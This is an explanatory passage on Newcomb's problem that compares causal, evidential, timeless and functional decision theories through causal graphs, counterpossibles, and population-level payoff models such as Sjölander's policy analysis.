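The smoking lesion has the same structure as graph (c), with the gene in place of the agent's type. Suppose that half of all people have the gene, that all carriers get cancer and nobody else does, and that 90% of carriers smoke but only 10% of non-carriers do. The probability of cancer is then 0.9 for smokers and 0.1 for abstainers. If the government stopped everyone from smoking, half of all people would still get cancer.

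With the same utilities as before, EDT values smoking at −899 and abstaining at −100, while CDT values them at −499 and −500. Statisticians call this kind of dependence through a common cause confounding, and Sjölander uses the case as a running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial. Abstainers are healthier as a group, just as one-boxers are richer, but that does not seem to be a reason to abstain, since abstaining does not change whether someone has the gene. A two-boxer can then ask why the answer should be different in Newcomb's problem, where the graph and the numbers are the same but the common cause is a disposition and the effect is a forecast.

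Sjölander's model suggests a difference between the smoking problem and Newcomb's problem that might justify both smoking and one-boxing. In that model, the gene affects neither an agent's decision theory nor their beliefs. If all agents followed EDT or CDT, their theory and beliefs would determine whether they smoked, so the gene could have no influence. The correlation between the gene and smoking must therefore come from people who decide in some other way, and it may not apply to an agent who uses EDT. Newcomb's predictor, however, is supposed to be reliable about such agents.

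According to *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed also doubts that the case is a good parallel to Newcomb's problem. If these doubts are right, the common intuition in favour of smoking supports CDT less than it appears to, because EDT might also recommend smoking.

### Links that an intervention does not cut

Graph (c) adds an earlier state that Nozick's story does not describe in detail. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (Poellinger 2013) stays closer to the story by adding a new kind of link instead. The paper is a reply to Wolfgang Spohn, a long-standing two-boxer who came to argue that causal decision theorists should one-box.

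Poellinger calls the new links epistemic contours. They have no direction and join variables that determine each other one-to-one without either causing the other. For example, a room's temperature in Celsius determines its temperature in Fahrenheit and vice versa, so neither can be changed without changing the other. An intervention on a variable therefore cuts the arrows into it but leaves its contours in place.

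In Poellinger's graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's deliberation causes the choice, the forecast causes the predictor to fill or not fill the box, and a contour joins the choice to the forecast. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The intervention do(A = 1) cuts the arrow from deliberation to choice.
2. The contour remains, so the forecast takes the value F = 1.
3. The predictor fills the box, and the agent receives $1,000,000.

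With do(A = 2), the same steps lead to an empty box and $1,000, so the agent should one-box. The graph has no arrow backwards in time, but it gives the same result as graph (a) with a perfect predictor.

Contours conflict with the Markov condition because the choice and the forecast stay dependent with no cause to explain the dependence. A variable could also receive one value from its causes and an incompatible one through a contour, so Poellinger adds rules to keep the graph consistent. One rule is to merge all variables joined by contours into a single point and check that the arrows still form no loop. The standard problem passes this test. A version in which the agent sees the forecast before choosing would fail it, because arrows would then lead from the merged point to the agent's deliberation and back.

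Poellinger justifies using a contour by treating a prediction as an image of the act it predicts. This fits a perfect predictor better than a fallible one, because a forecast that is wrong 10% of the time does not correspond one-to-one with the choice. One could add the errors between an ideal forecast and the filling of the box, and recover the expected payoffs of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

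The more serious problem is that a forecast and a choice are separate events at different times. Two temperature scales describe one fact and cannot disagree, but it makes sense to suppose that a forecast is wrong, even if it never is. Two-boxers hold that the forecast would stay the same if the agent chose differently, and anyone who adds a link that no intervention can cut is assuming that they are mistaken. Poellinger accepts that this account would not survive scrutiny as a description of the physical events, but defends it as a description of how people organise what they know. It may well explain why one-boxing seems natural to people who take "he will have predicted it" as part of what choosing means, but it doesn't show that they could affect what is in the box.

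### Can causal and evidential dependence come apart for the agent?

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) changes the account of causation, whereas Poellinger changes the graph. Price proposes that causal beliefs are, by definition, guides to the conditional probabilities an agent needs when deliberating. On this view, if an outcome depends evidentially on the act from the agent's own standpoint, it also depends causally on the act.

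The model for this proposal is Lewis's account of chance. Lewis held that our degrees of belief should follow the known chances, so we should believe to degree 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. He made an exception for when we have evidence that comes from the outcome itself, for instance through a reliable crystal ball, and should follow that evidence instead. Price argues that this exception fits badly with Lewis's causal decision theory.

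In Price's example, God offers a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet pays $100 on heads and $50 on tails. Satan, whom the agent trusts, adds that the coin lands tails on 99% of the occasions when the agent bets. The expected payoff is $50 for heads and $25 for tails if the agent uses only the coin's chances, but $1 for heads and $49.50 for tails if the agent uses Satan's information.

If the agent has to bet, Satan's information makes the probability of heads 0.01, and Lewis's exception favours tails. If the agent may also decline to bet, Satan's figure is conditional on the agent betting, and Lewis's CDT does not allow weights that are conditional on an act. Price concludes that CDT then has to use 0.5 instead and recommend heads, so adding an option that nobody would want reverses the advice.

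Price lets evidence guide the choice in both versions, and treats Newcomb's problem the same way. We could say that causation is strange when a predictor is this good, so that CDT itself recommends one-boxing. Or we could keep the usual notion of causation and accept that rational choice departs from it in such cases. Price thinks the agent should one-box on either description. In realistic medical cases, Price agrees with CDT and argues that followers of EDT should too.

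A defender of CDT can question whether Satan's information justifies a probability of 0.5 for heads. If b is the agent's probability of betting, the unconditional probability of heads is 0.01 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b). Heads is the better bet only if this exceeds 1/3, so b must be below about 0.34. An agent who is nearly certain to accept a free bet would choose tails under CDT too. Price's argument therefore works only if agents either have no probabilities for their own acts, as Levi held, or doubt that they will take free money.

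The other reply is that if causal dependence follows the evidence, it varies with the standpoint. Nozick's friend can see into the opaque box, so the friend does not revise their beliefs about its contents when the agent reaches for one box or two. The contents would then depend on the choice from the agent's standpoint but not from the friend's, although both are looking at the same boxes. Price answers that this is not a general relativism about causation, because agents have a special relation to their own acts that observers lack. But the coin-toss experiment would give the same result whoever ran it, so at least one kind of dependence does not vary with the standpoint, and two-boxers can say that they meant this kind.

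Price's comparison with crystal balls is also more convincing for some predictors than for others. Satan has information about a toss that has not yet happened and that no earlier fact determines. A predictor who scans brains has information about the agent's past, as in graph (c), and needs no access to the future. Price limits the argument for one-boxing to the more supernatural versions of the problem and accepts that the standard story can be read in several ways. If the predictor uses a brain scan, the common cause explains the predictor's success in an ordinary way, and there is little reason to call the causation strange.

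## What follows if the graph includes the agent's decision process?

In the usual graph for Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends two-boxing because intervening on the choice does not change the agent's earlier state or, therefore, the forecast. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that the agent should instead evaluate interventions on the decision process that produces the choice. An ordinary causal calculation then favours one-boxing, provided that the agent can still control what the predictor examined.

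### Intervening one step earlier

Let D be the agent's decision process, with value 1 if it leads to one-boxing and 2 if it leads to two-boxing. Arrows run from D to the choice A and to the forecast F. Suppose that half of all agents have each kind of process, that everyone acts as their process directs, and that the predictor identifies the process correctly 90% of the time. A and F then have the same joint distribution as in the running example, and we can evaluate the options at D:

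1. Set D = 1. The agent takes one box, and the predictor forecasts this with probability 0.9, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000.
2. Set D = 2. The agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one full with probability 0.1, so the expected payoff is $101,000.

These figures match EDT's, but here they come from following the arrows from a cause to its effects. Intervening on A in the same graph still favours two-boxing.

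The errors could also come from the agents, as in the earlier story of one-boxing and two-boxing types, where the predictor always recognised an agent's type but 10% of agents acted against their type. Setting D to 1 then guarantees a full box, and the agent also takes the extra $1,000 one time in ten. Setting D to 2 guarantees an empty box, and the agent leaves the $1,000 behind one time in ten.

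| Where we intervene | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| On the choice A | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| On D, if the predictor makes the errors | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| On D, if agents sometimes act against their process | $1,000,100 | $900 |

Nobody disputes the lower rows for an agent whom the predictor has yet to examine. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines people who have evolved the ability to make irrevocable resolutions. A follower of CDT with this ability would resolve to one-box before the examination, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill the box. The same person would see no point in resolving not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, since no resolution can remove a gene. Yudkowsky concludes that the two problems differ in structure even under CDT. They do differ before the examination, but once the predictor has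 filled the boxes, a follower of CDT has no more reason to resolve to one-box than to resolve not to smoke.

### Spohn's reflexive decision graphs

Wolfgang Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he keeps CDT but argues that its followers have been using the wrong graph.

The decision graphs that CDT normally uses contain actions, which the agent controls directly, and occurrences, which the agent can influence at most indirectly. No arrows lead into the actions. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from A and F to the payoff, and there is no arrow between A and F, so two-boxing is better. A reflexive decision graph adds a decision node, which represents the agent's whole decision situation: the beliefs and desires, and the intention they lead to. Each action has exactly one decision node as its direct cause. A decision node can also have side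 effects, as when someone's face reveals what they intend to do. Spohn says the whole argument depends on this possibility.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how such side effects can matter. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scanner detects at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and the reward does not depend on whether you drink it. If you put off the decision until noon, you have no reason to drink, because the scanner has already taken its reading. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the reading and the drinking, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness. Spohn concludes that you should decide early, refuse to reconsider, and drink.

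Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the decision situation causes both the choice and the forecast. Spohn contrasts this with an earlier graph by Ellery Eells, in which an unknown factor influences both the forecast and the decision situation. In Eells's graph, the decision doesn't affect the forecast, and agents who know their own decision situation learn nothing more about the forecast from their act, so they should two-box.

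A reflexive graph and an ordinary one can represent the same decision, so Spohn needs a rule for turning one into the other. The usual steps would be these:

1. Delete the decision node. A and F are still statistically dependent, so draw an arrow between them, from the earlier variable to the later one. Here it runs from F to A.
2. Cut all arrows into the action. The new arrow disappears, and two-boxing is better again.

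Spohn changes step 1 so that the arrow always starts at the action, even if it has to run backwards in time. Step 2 then leaves the arrow in place, and the agent should one-box. This "shadow arrow" indicates that a common cause, the decision, is no longer in the graph. It does not stand for backward causation.

The reason for the change is that a decision's side effects should count equally whether they occur before or after the act. This is convincing if the agent is now settling the decision node. If the node took its value yesterday and the agent is now settling only the act, the usual rule is correct and the shadow arrow is misleading. We therefore cannot tell from the change which situation the agent is in.

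Spohn does not accept EDT and still recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. He would change this advice only if the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking, in which case a rational person should avoid having the desire. In his view, evidence from an act matters only when it arises because the decision is a common cause.

### The output of a shared computation

Yudkowsky adds a different kind of node, which represents the output of a computation. In his motivating example, two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected them transistor by transistor, and a trustworthy source has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You give each answer a probability of 0.5.

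You have inspected both calculators and know their complete physical state, so by the causal Markov condition their displays should be independent. The probability that the Mongolia calculator shows 669,186 and the Neptune calculator shows 669,168 would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But you are practically certain that the displays will match. Yudkowsky restores the Markov condition by adding a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. Once you learn the result, for instance from a third calculator, the displays are independent.

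A timeless decision diagram treats the agent's decision in the same way. Its node D is the output of the computation that produces the choice, and arrows run from D to the choice and to the forecast of any predictor who works out the same result. Timeless decision theory evaluates the options at D, so it recommends one-boxing. Yudkowsky notes that people can use the diagrams without accepting the theory. A two-boxer could include D in the graph and still intervene on A.

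Functional decision theory (FDT) is the successor to this theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent's decision process as carrying out a fixed mathematical function from beliefs and goals to actions. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, brought the theory to an academic philosophy journal. The agent should ask which output of that function would give the best outcome. In the present notation, the rule for Newcomb's problem is

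EU(a) = Σ P(F = f | do(D = a)) × U(a, f).

Yudkowsky and Soares calculate expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing when the predictor is right 99% of the time. *Cheating Death in Damascus* has the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action". *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that FDT behaves just like CDT if only the agent's action depends on the decision function.

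### How this link differs from a common cause and a correlation

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function's output, so an agent who supposes that the output was different also supposes that both systems behaved differently.

When the dependence comes from a physical common cause, by contrast, full knowledge of the physical causes removes it. Yudkowsky describes two envelopes that contain the same die roll, one sent to Mongolia and one to Neptune. In each place, someone adds the number to the roll of a local die. The two sums are correlated, but anyone who knows the number in the envelopes learns nothing about one sum from the other. Full knowledge of the physical causes doesn't remove the dependence between the calculators, because the result of the arithmetic is still unknown. We would still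 expect the calculators to agree if they had no shared history, for example if humans and aliens had built them independently at opposite ends of the universe.

Correlation alone is weaker than either causal or subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the calculation had come out differently.

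FDT uses this distinction to recommend both one-boxing and smoking. Its graph has an arrow from D to the forecast, because the predictor works out what the agent will decide, but no arrow from D to the lesion. So when the agent supposes a different decision, it also supposes a different forecast but holds the probability of cancer fixed. A calculation from the joint probabilities alone cannot separate the two problems.

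The comparison with calculators also raises a difficulty for FDT, which needs D to be both a fixed mathematical fact, like the product 678 × 987, and something that the agent settles by deciding. Nobody can change that product by intervening on it. Yudkowsky introduces the node for the product to represent ignorance about a fixed fact, and acknowledges that a reasoner who knew every logical consequence of their beliefs would not need it.

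### Does the agent control the decision process?

In the standard story, the agent may hear of the problem only when standing in front of the boxes. Spohn answers that the agent may start deliberating then but have been committed to one-boxing all along, by being rational. You probably believed that there are no polar bears in Africa long before anyone asked, and deliberation can similarly reveal a decision already in place. Spohn concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of the account.

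Neal objects that it contradicts common sense, since people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. In Neal's version of the problem, participants enter a deliberation room after the boxes are filled, with pencil, paper and plenty of time. They are free, in the ordinary sense, to change their minds, whether or not their thinking is deterministic.

We can add this objection to the graph by splitting D in two. Let D₀ be the decision process when the predictor examines it, and D₁ the process when the agent chooses. Arrows run from D₀ to the forecast and to D₁, and from D₁ to the choice. Suppose half of all agents have each value of D₀, the predictor reads it perfectly, and 10% of agents of each kind later change their minds. The predictor's accuracy is again 90%. Setting D₀ to 1 guarantees a full box, but setting D₁ to 1 leaves the probability of a full box at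 0.5. CDT therefore still favours two-boxing for an agent who can now control only D₁.

Spohn could reply that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so a committed agent has no separate D₁ to set. That reply works for the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem it leads to a dilemma. If the agent settled the matter before the examination, two-boxers can agree that one-boxing was the better commitment, but the agent has nothing left to decide at the boxes. If the matter is still open, the forecast does not depend on how the agent settles it. If keeping a commitment is still a choice, like keeping a promise, as Joe Carlsmith says in a comment written years after *Can you control the past?* (2021), then the agent has to evaluate that choice after the predictor has filled the boxes.

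FDT has a better answer to the point about reconsidering. A predictor who models the whole deliberation also models any change of mind. The output D is the conclusion of that deliberation, not the agent's view during the examination. D is a mathematical fact, so it has no date. If the model is perfect and the agent is deterministic, no D₁ can differ from what the predictor computed.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a deterministic AI system and a perfect copy of it, in separate rooms with identical inputs and a whiteboard each. If one writes "up", so does the other, and neither can make the boards differ. Neither causally influences the other, but Carlsmith holds that each controls what appears on the other's board. The same reasoning would apply to a copy that a predictor ran yesterday.

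A reader called Dweomite questions this in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. If a deterministic program writes "up" on a given input, then supposing that it writes "down" contradicts the facts. We could then infer either that the other board reads "down", because the programs are identical, or that it reads "up", because that is what the program writes. If we rule out mismatched boards as impossible, we should also rule out the matching pair that the program does not produce.

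A defender of FDT can reply that every theory of choice has to consider acts the agent will not perform. When a deterministic agent uses CDT, the rejected act also conflicts with the past and the laws of physics. Yudkowsky and Soares treat these hypothetical scenarios as tools for comparing options, not as worlds that could have existed. This seems a fair reply to the charge that deliberation makes no sense for a deterministic agent. But it doesn't explain why the agent should hold fixed the match between choice and forecast in the hypothetical scenario, rather than the contents of the box, and this is the point two-boxers dispute.

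The two sides may be answering different questions. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that CDT can assess agents as well as acts. On this view, it can be best to be the sort of person who one-boxes, even though two-boxing is the right act. In the table above, that would mean evaluating D and A separately. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) calls the debate over FDT an impasse and proposes reading FDT as a theory about commitments.

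These proposals leave out part of what FDT recommends. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, dxu notes that a follower of CDT who commits to one-boxing today will one-box only with predictors who make their forecasts after the commitment. If a predictor made the forecast last week, CDT gives the agent no reason to commit to one-boxing, even if the predictor foresaw everything the agent would think. FDT recommends one-boxing in both cases.

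An agent might control the forecast in the ordinary causal sense if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require such a simulation, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it was a simulation. The agent may therefore be the simulation, whose choice causally determines whether the predictor fills the box, so Neal thinks that CDT recommends one-boxing in that case. The argument needs no node for a mathematical output, but it applies only to predictors that run such a simulation.

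### Supposing that a computation had a different output

If a function returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so by mathematical necessity, but FDT requires asking what would happen if it returned "both boxes". A conditional like this, whose "if" clause cannot be true, is called a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles.

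Yudkowsky and Soares's formula avoids part of the problem by assuming a graph that specifies what would change along with D. Once we have the graph, the do-operator works as usual. Pearl and others have worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for subjunctive dependence.

Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why this is more than a missing detail:

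- In mathematics, anything follows from a false mathematical statement. If FDT used that kind of supposing, a two-boxing output would imply an empty box, a full box and a box containing a round square.
- After the supposition, the agent would still be certain of elementary arithmetic, which contradicts the supposed output. The agent's degrees of belief would then break the laws of probability.
- The supposition concerns a function, not an event at a particular time and place. It is unclear whether the function's outputs for other decision problems should stay the same.

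Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT also needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, those about how other people's predictions would change. The reply is stronger for an agent who has not yet worked out what their function returns, because that agent is in the same position as the mathematicians, but it does not help an agent who already knows the output.

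Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is true of some agents and false of others. Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The phrase "the agent's decision algorithm" can refer to the function the agent actually has, or to whichever function the agent has in the situation under discussion. On the second reading, the algorithm could have returned a different answer because the agent could have had a different algorithm, and no mathematical fact has to change.

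Kocurek, who favours CDT, argues that this reading is enough for nearly all human agents, since people do not know which function describes their decision-making. An AI system with access to its own source code might know, and would then need to reason with real counterpossibles. Kocurek proposes that such an agent reason by reinterpreting the terms of the supposition, much as someone can work out what would follow if a word meant something else. The laws of probability would still hold in the language a theorist uses to describe the agent.

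The second reading makes FDT easier to understand, but it brings back the problem of timing. Suppose an agent who is about to two-box had a different algorithm. If the algorithm changed after the predictor examined it, the forecast would be the same and the box would still be empty. The box would be full only if the algorithm had already been different when the predictor examined it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point when they reject a version of FDT that asks "What if I used a different decision function?" Under that version, the agent would also have to imagine that every predictor had responded to the replacement. With an ordinary, contingent decision process, one-boxing again requires the agent to evaluate something that was in place before the forecast, as it does for Spohn.

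### When does a predictor run the agent's computation?

MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting a choice involve nothing like the agent's algorithm. For example, a predictor might ask only where people come from, because Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. On the most natural interpretation, FDT treats this as mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. It would also recommend two-boxing with the predictor who sorted people into two categories and was right 77% of the time, even though EDT strongly favours one-boxing in that case. Abram Demski, a researcher on these theories, suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill replies that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor worked.

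*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives examples of predictions that depend on the agent's decision algorithm and of predictions that don't. In one example, Death consults an appointment book that reliably lists where each person will be. According to the paper, the entry depends on the person's decision algorithm, even though Death knows nothing about how the algorithm works. In another, a predictor bases its forecast only on eye colour, and 99% of blue-eyed people two-box. A blue-eyed agent who knows this should two-box, because the forecast does not depend on their algorithm.

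As it stands, the eye-colour case does not separate FDT from EDT. An agent who knows both the method and their own eye colour already knows that the box is empty, so EDT also recommends two-boxing. If the agent had never seen a mirror, one-boxing would be evidence of some other eye colour, and EDT could favour it while FDT would not. The appointment book is harder to classify. If reliability is enough for dependence, a reliable survey of nationalities should count too, which brings FDT close to EDT. If the predictor has to model the agent's reasoning, whether the book counts depends on how it came to be accurate.

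MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice can change abruptly. Suppose a physical process in some people makes them likely to one-box and also mechanically causes money to be put in the box. FDT treats this process like the lesion and recommends two-boxing. If someone instead inspects the process, infers who will one-box, and puts the money in, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. There are intermediate cases in which the inspector understands less and less of what they are doing, and at some point a tiny difference has to reverse the advice.

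A graded notion of dependence would weaken this objection. Suppose the forecast copies the output of the agent's computation with probability w, and otherwise comes from something unrelated to it. Then P(F = 1 | do(D = 1)) exceeds P(F = 1 | do(D = 2)) by exactly w, and FDT favours one-boxing when w is above 0.001. The advice still changes at that threshold, but the difference in expected payoff shrinks smoothly to zero as w approaches it, as it does at the threshold for EDT. This leaves out how to measure w for a predictor who understands the agent only roughly. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms and that no full theory exists yet.

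MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether the predictor and the agent run the same algorithm, even when the predictor simulates the agent in detail. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If its minus sign means what ours means, it computes the negative of each answer. If the sign means "positive" in that country, it runs the same algorithm as ours with different notation, and nothing in the machine determines which description is right.

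This example need not be a serious problem for FDT, because under either description a different result on our calculator would go with a different result on the foreign one. An agent can use that link without deciding whether the algorithms are identical. But MacAskill adds that, on most accounts of physical computation, a single process can count as running many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under some mapping, and an agent following FDT would then suppose that the economy changed along with its decision. To exclude such mappings, FDT needs an account of which ones count.

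Demski replies in the comments on MacAskill's critique that FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term, so some of its vagueness is deliberate. Other theories also have trouble with agents that are computer programs. EDT, for example, has difficulty when an agent can prove too much about its own actions, which is a fair reason not to treat FDT as uniquely incomplete. But for a person facing a predictor who uses a questionnaire or a brain scan, EDT and CDT both have definite recommendations once we specify the probabilities and what the choice can influence. FDT's recommendation also depends on whether the predictor's method counts as tracking the person's computation.

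## Which decision rule earns more across a population or over repeated play?

We could also judge decision theories by their results. One-boxers leave with far more money on average than two-boxers, and defenders of two-boxing accept this. Whether it counts against two-boxing depends on whose winnings we compare and what we hold fixed.

### The argument from riches

One-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents this argument as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxed and won $1,000,000, and Chloe, who two-boxed and won $1,000. A single result could be luck, so Erica appeals to the long run. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she can expect to average $900,000 per game and Chloe $101,000, and the more games they play, the less likely their averages are to be far from these figures. Erica concludes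 that two-boxing is irrational because it predictably leaves people poorer than others who face the same choice.

Erica specifies "the same choice" because of Fred, who played a version in which both boxes were transparent. Fred saw the million and took only that box, leaving the $1,000 behind. He is richer than Erica, who found that box empty when she played the transparent version, but she still thinks he made a mistake. She says Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, uses the transparent version against EDT. EDT recommends taking both boxes in this version, so its followers usually find the million missing, just as followers of CDT do. Anyone whose theory recommends one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent could ask followers of EDT and CDT alike why they aren't rich.

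Chloe replies that the predictor offered Erica more. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* gives the same reply: when the two-boxers chose, there was no million for them to take. In Chloe's long run, the two boxes together hold $101,000 on average, and she takes it all. In Erica's, they hold $901,000 on average, and she leaves $1,000 behind every time. Chloe compares each choice only with what the other would have brought in the same games. By that measure, two-boxing gains $1,000 per game and one-boxing loses $1,000.

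Allan Gibbard and William Harper had concluded that a good predictor can reward irrationality. Lewis asked whether one-boxers have to accept this too. If they do, a predictor should be able to leave the million for people it expects to make whichever choice EDT condemns. If EDT condemns one-boxing, the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers and nearly all of them find it, so EDT recommends one-boxing, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if EDT condemns two-boxing. If EDT condemns neither, the predictor never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and EDT condemns one-boxing, which is again a contradiction. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff, since one-boxers can consistently treat predictable riches as a sign of rationality and two-boxers can consistently refuse to.

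Other games raise problems for both measures. Suppose the predictor pays the million into the player's bank account the day before, and the player then decides whether to accept another $1,000. Erica would still refuse the $1,000. But if we measure success by the change in a player's wealth on the day of the choice, people who accept the $1,000 now come out ahead, although only the timing of the million's payment has changed. Chloe uses this case to argue that we should compare a player's wealth with what it would have been under the other choice.

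Chloe's own measure does badly in a game with two envelopes, where the player may take only one. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time. People who take X average $10 and would have averaged $10 more by taking Y. People who take Y get $20 but would have averaged $70 more by taking X. Her measure therefore favors X, even though people who take X predictably earn half as much as people who take Y. She accepts this, but it seems a serious drawback in a measure meant to connect rationality with riches.

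### Varying the act or varying the rule

Greene suggests treating decision theory as an experimental science, with tests like drug trials. If an experimenter varies people's acts and controls for the forecast, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies the decision theory people use, people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million. On this view, advocates of one-boxing and two-boxing disagree about what to vary. Greene prefers to vary the theory, because it would be odd if being rational made people do worse when their beliefs, abilities and luck are equal.

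Greene also holds that the success of one-boxing theories follows from the predictor's accuracy. This follows only if the predictor would stay accurate when an experimenter assigned the theories. A predictor who has only learned which kinds of people tend to one-box could do no better than chance after someone trained half of each kind to decide differently. Sjölander's model explicitly assumes that the predictor would stay accurate under such an assignment.

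### A model of rules, forecasts and payoffs

The model consists of structural equations, which give each variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term, ε, that stands for everything else that affects it. For Newcomb's problem they are:

- G = f(ε_G), the background factors available to the predictor, such as age, sex and education;
- D = f(G, ε_D), the decision theory that the agent follows;
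- S = f(G, D, ε_S), the agent's subjective model of the situation;
- F = f(G, D, ε_F), the forecast;
- A = f(G, D, S, ε_A), the choice;
- U = M × [F = 1] + K × [A = 2], the payoff, where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not.

The function f differs from line to line, and the error terms are statistically independent. One draw of all the error terms determines every variable, so Sjölander treats an agent as one draw and a population as the distribution the draws come from.

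The comparison between theories depends on whether the graph has an arrow from D to F. The arrow is there if the predictor can observe things that an agent's decision theory affects, such as eye movements, body language or brain activity. A predictor that uses only facts like age and schooling gives no such arrow, because those facts would stay the same if the agent adopted another theory.

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often declare one theory better than another without saying what they are measuring. The measure in this model takes the point of view of a policy-maker who could make everyone follow a certain rule, d, perhaps through education. The best rule is the one with the highest mean payoff, E(U | do(D = d)). To compare CDT and EDT, we can proceed as follows:

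1. For any rule, the mean payoff is M × P(F = 1 | do(D = d)) + K × P(A = 2 | do(D = d)).
2. Under CDT everyone two-boxes, so the mean is M × P(F = 1 | do(D = CDT)) + K.
3. Under EDT everyone one-boxes, provided that the gap exceeds K/M, so the mean is M × P(F = 1 | do(D = EDT)).
4. Let Δ be the causal effect of the rule on the forecast, P(F = 1 | do(D = EDT)) − P(F = 1 | do(D = CDT)). Subtracting the mean for EDT from the mean for CDT leaves K − M × Δ.

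CDT therefore earns more than EDT exactly when Δ is below K/M, or 0.001. If Δ = 0, CDT is ahead by the whole $1,000. If Δ = 0.0005, the more favorable predictions that EDT agents receive are worth $500 per person, and CDT is still ahead by $500. If Δ = 0.8, those predictions are worth $800,000 per person, and EDT is ahead by $799,000.

### A large gap without a causal effect

Δ and the gap have the same threshold but measure different things. The gap compares people who one-box with people who two-box, while Δ compares what would happen to the whole population under two policies. The two can differ widely, as in MacAskill's example of a predictor who asks only where people come from.

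Suppose half the population is Scottish and half English. Ninety percent of Scots follow EDT and one-box, and the rest follow CDT and two-box. Among the English, the shares are reversed. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for every Scot and two-boxing for every English person, so the opaque box is full for 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers, a gap of 0.8. Now suppose a policy-maker makes everyone follow EDT. All the English now one-box, but the predictor still leaves their boxes empty. Half the boxes are full under this policy, as they would be if everyone followed CDT, so Δ = 0.

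The table compares this predictor with two others who face the same population:

| What the predictor uses | Gap | Δ | Mean payoff if all follow EDT | Mean payoff if all follow CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality alone | 0.8 | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Nationality, except for a random 1 in 2,000 people whose decision theory the predictor reads perfectly | 0.8001 | 0.0005 | $500,250 | $500,750 |
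| Decision theory, which the predictor reads correctly 90% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

EDT recommends one-boxing in every row because its followers base their decision on the gap. Sjölander assumes they have correct figures for the original, mixed population. They couldn't get those figures from the population the policy creates, because nobody in it two-boxes. In the last row the gap equals Δ because the only trait of the agent that affects the forecast is the decision theory.

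We can't tell from Newcomb's story which row it belongs in. Neal's feasible predictors use statistical patterns, possibly including a participant's history, such as grades and place of birth, so they could have a large gap and a small Δ. A brain scan that picks up how a person makes decisions would be closer to the last row. By this measure, functional decision theory would do as well as the better policy in each row, if it two-boxes whenever the forecast hardly depends on the agent's decision process.

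Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, replace the policy-maker with evolution. They match predictors at random with people of two types. One type takes its own predictability into account and one-boxes, while the other ignores it and two-boxes. If the predictors can observe a person's type, evolution favours the one-boxers. A causal analysis confirms that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causation, as we would expect when the type influences the forecast.

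Two-boxers can accept all of this, just as they can agree that committing to one-boxing before the predictor examines them earns more. We can use Δ to decide which rule to spread, but we need a further argument to show that an individual should act on that rule when it is too late to affect the forecast.

### Personal decision theory

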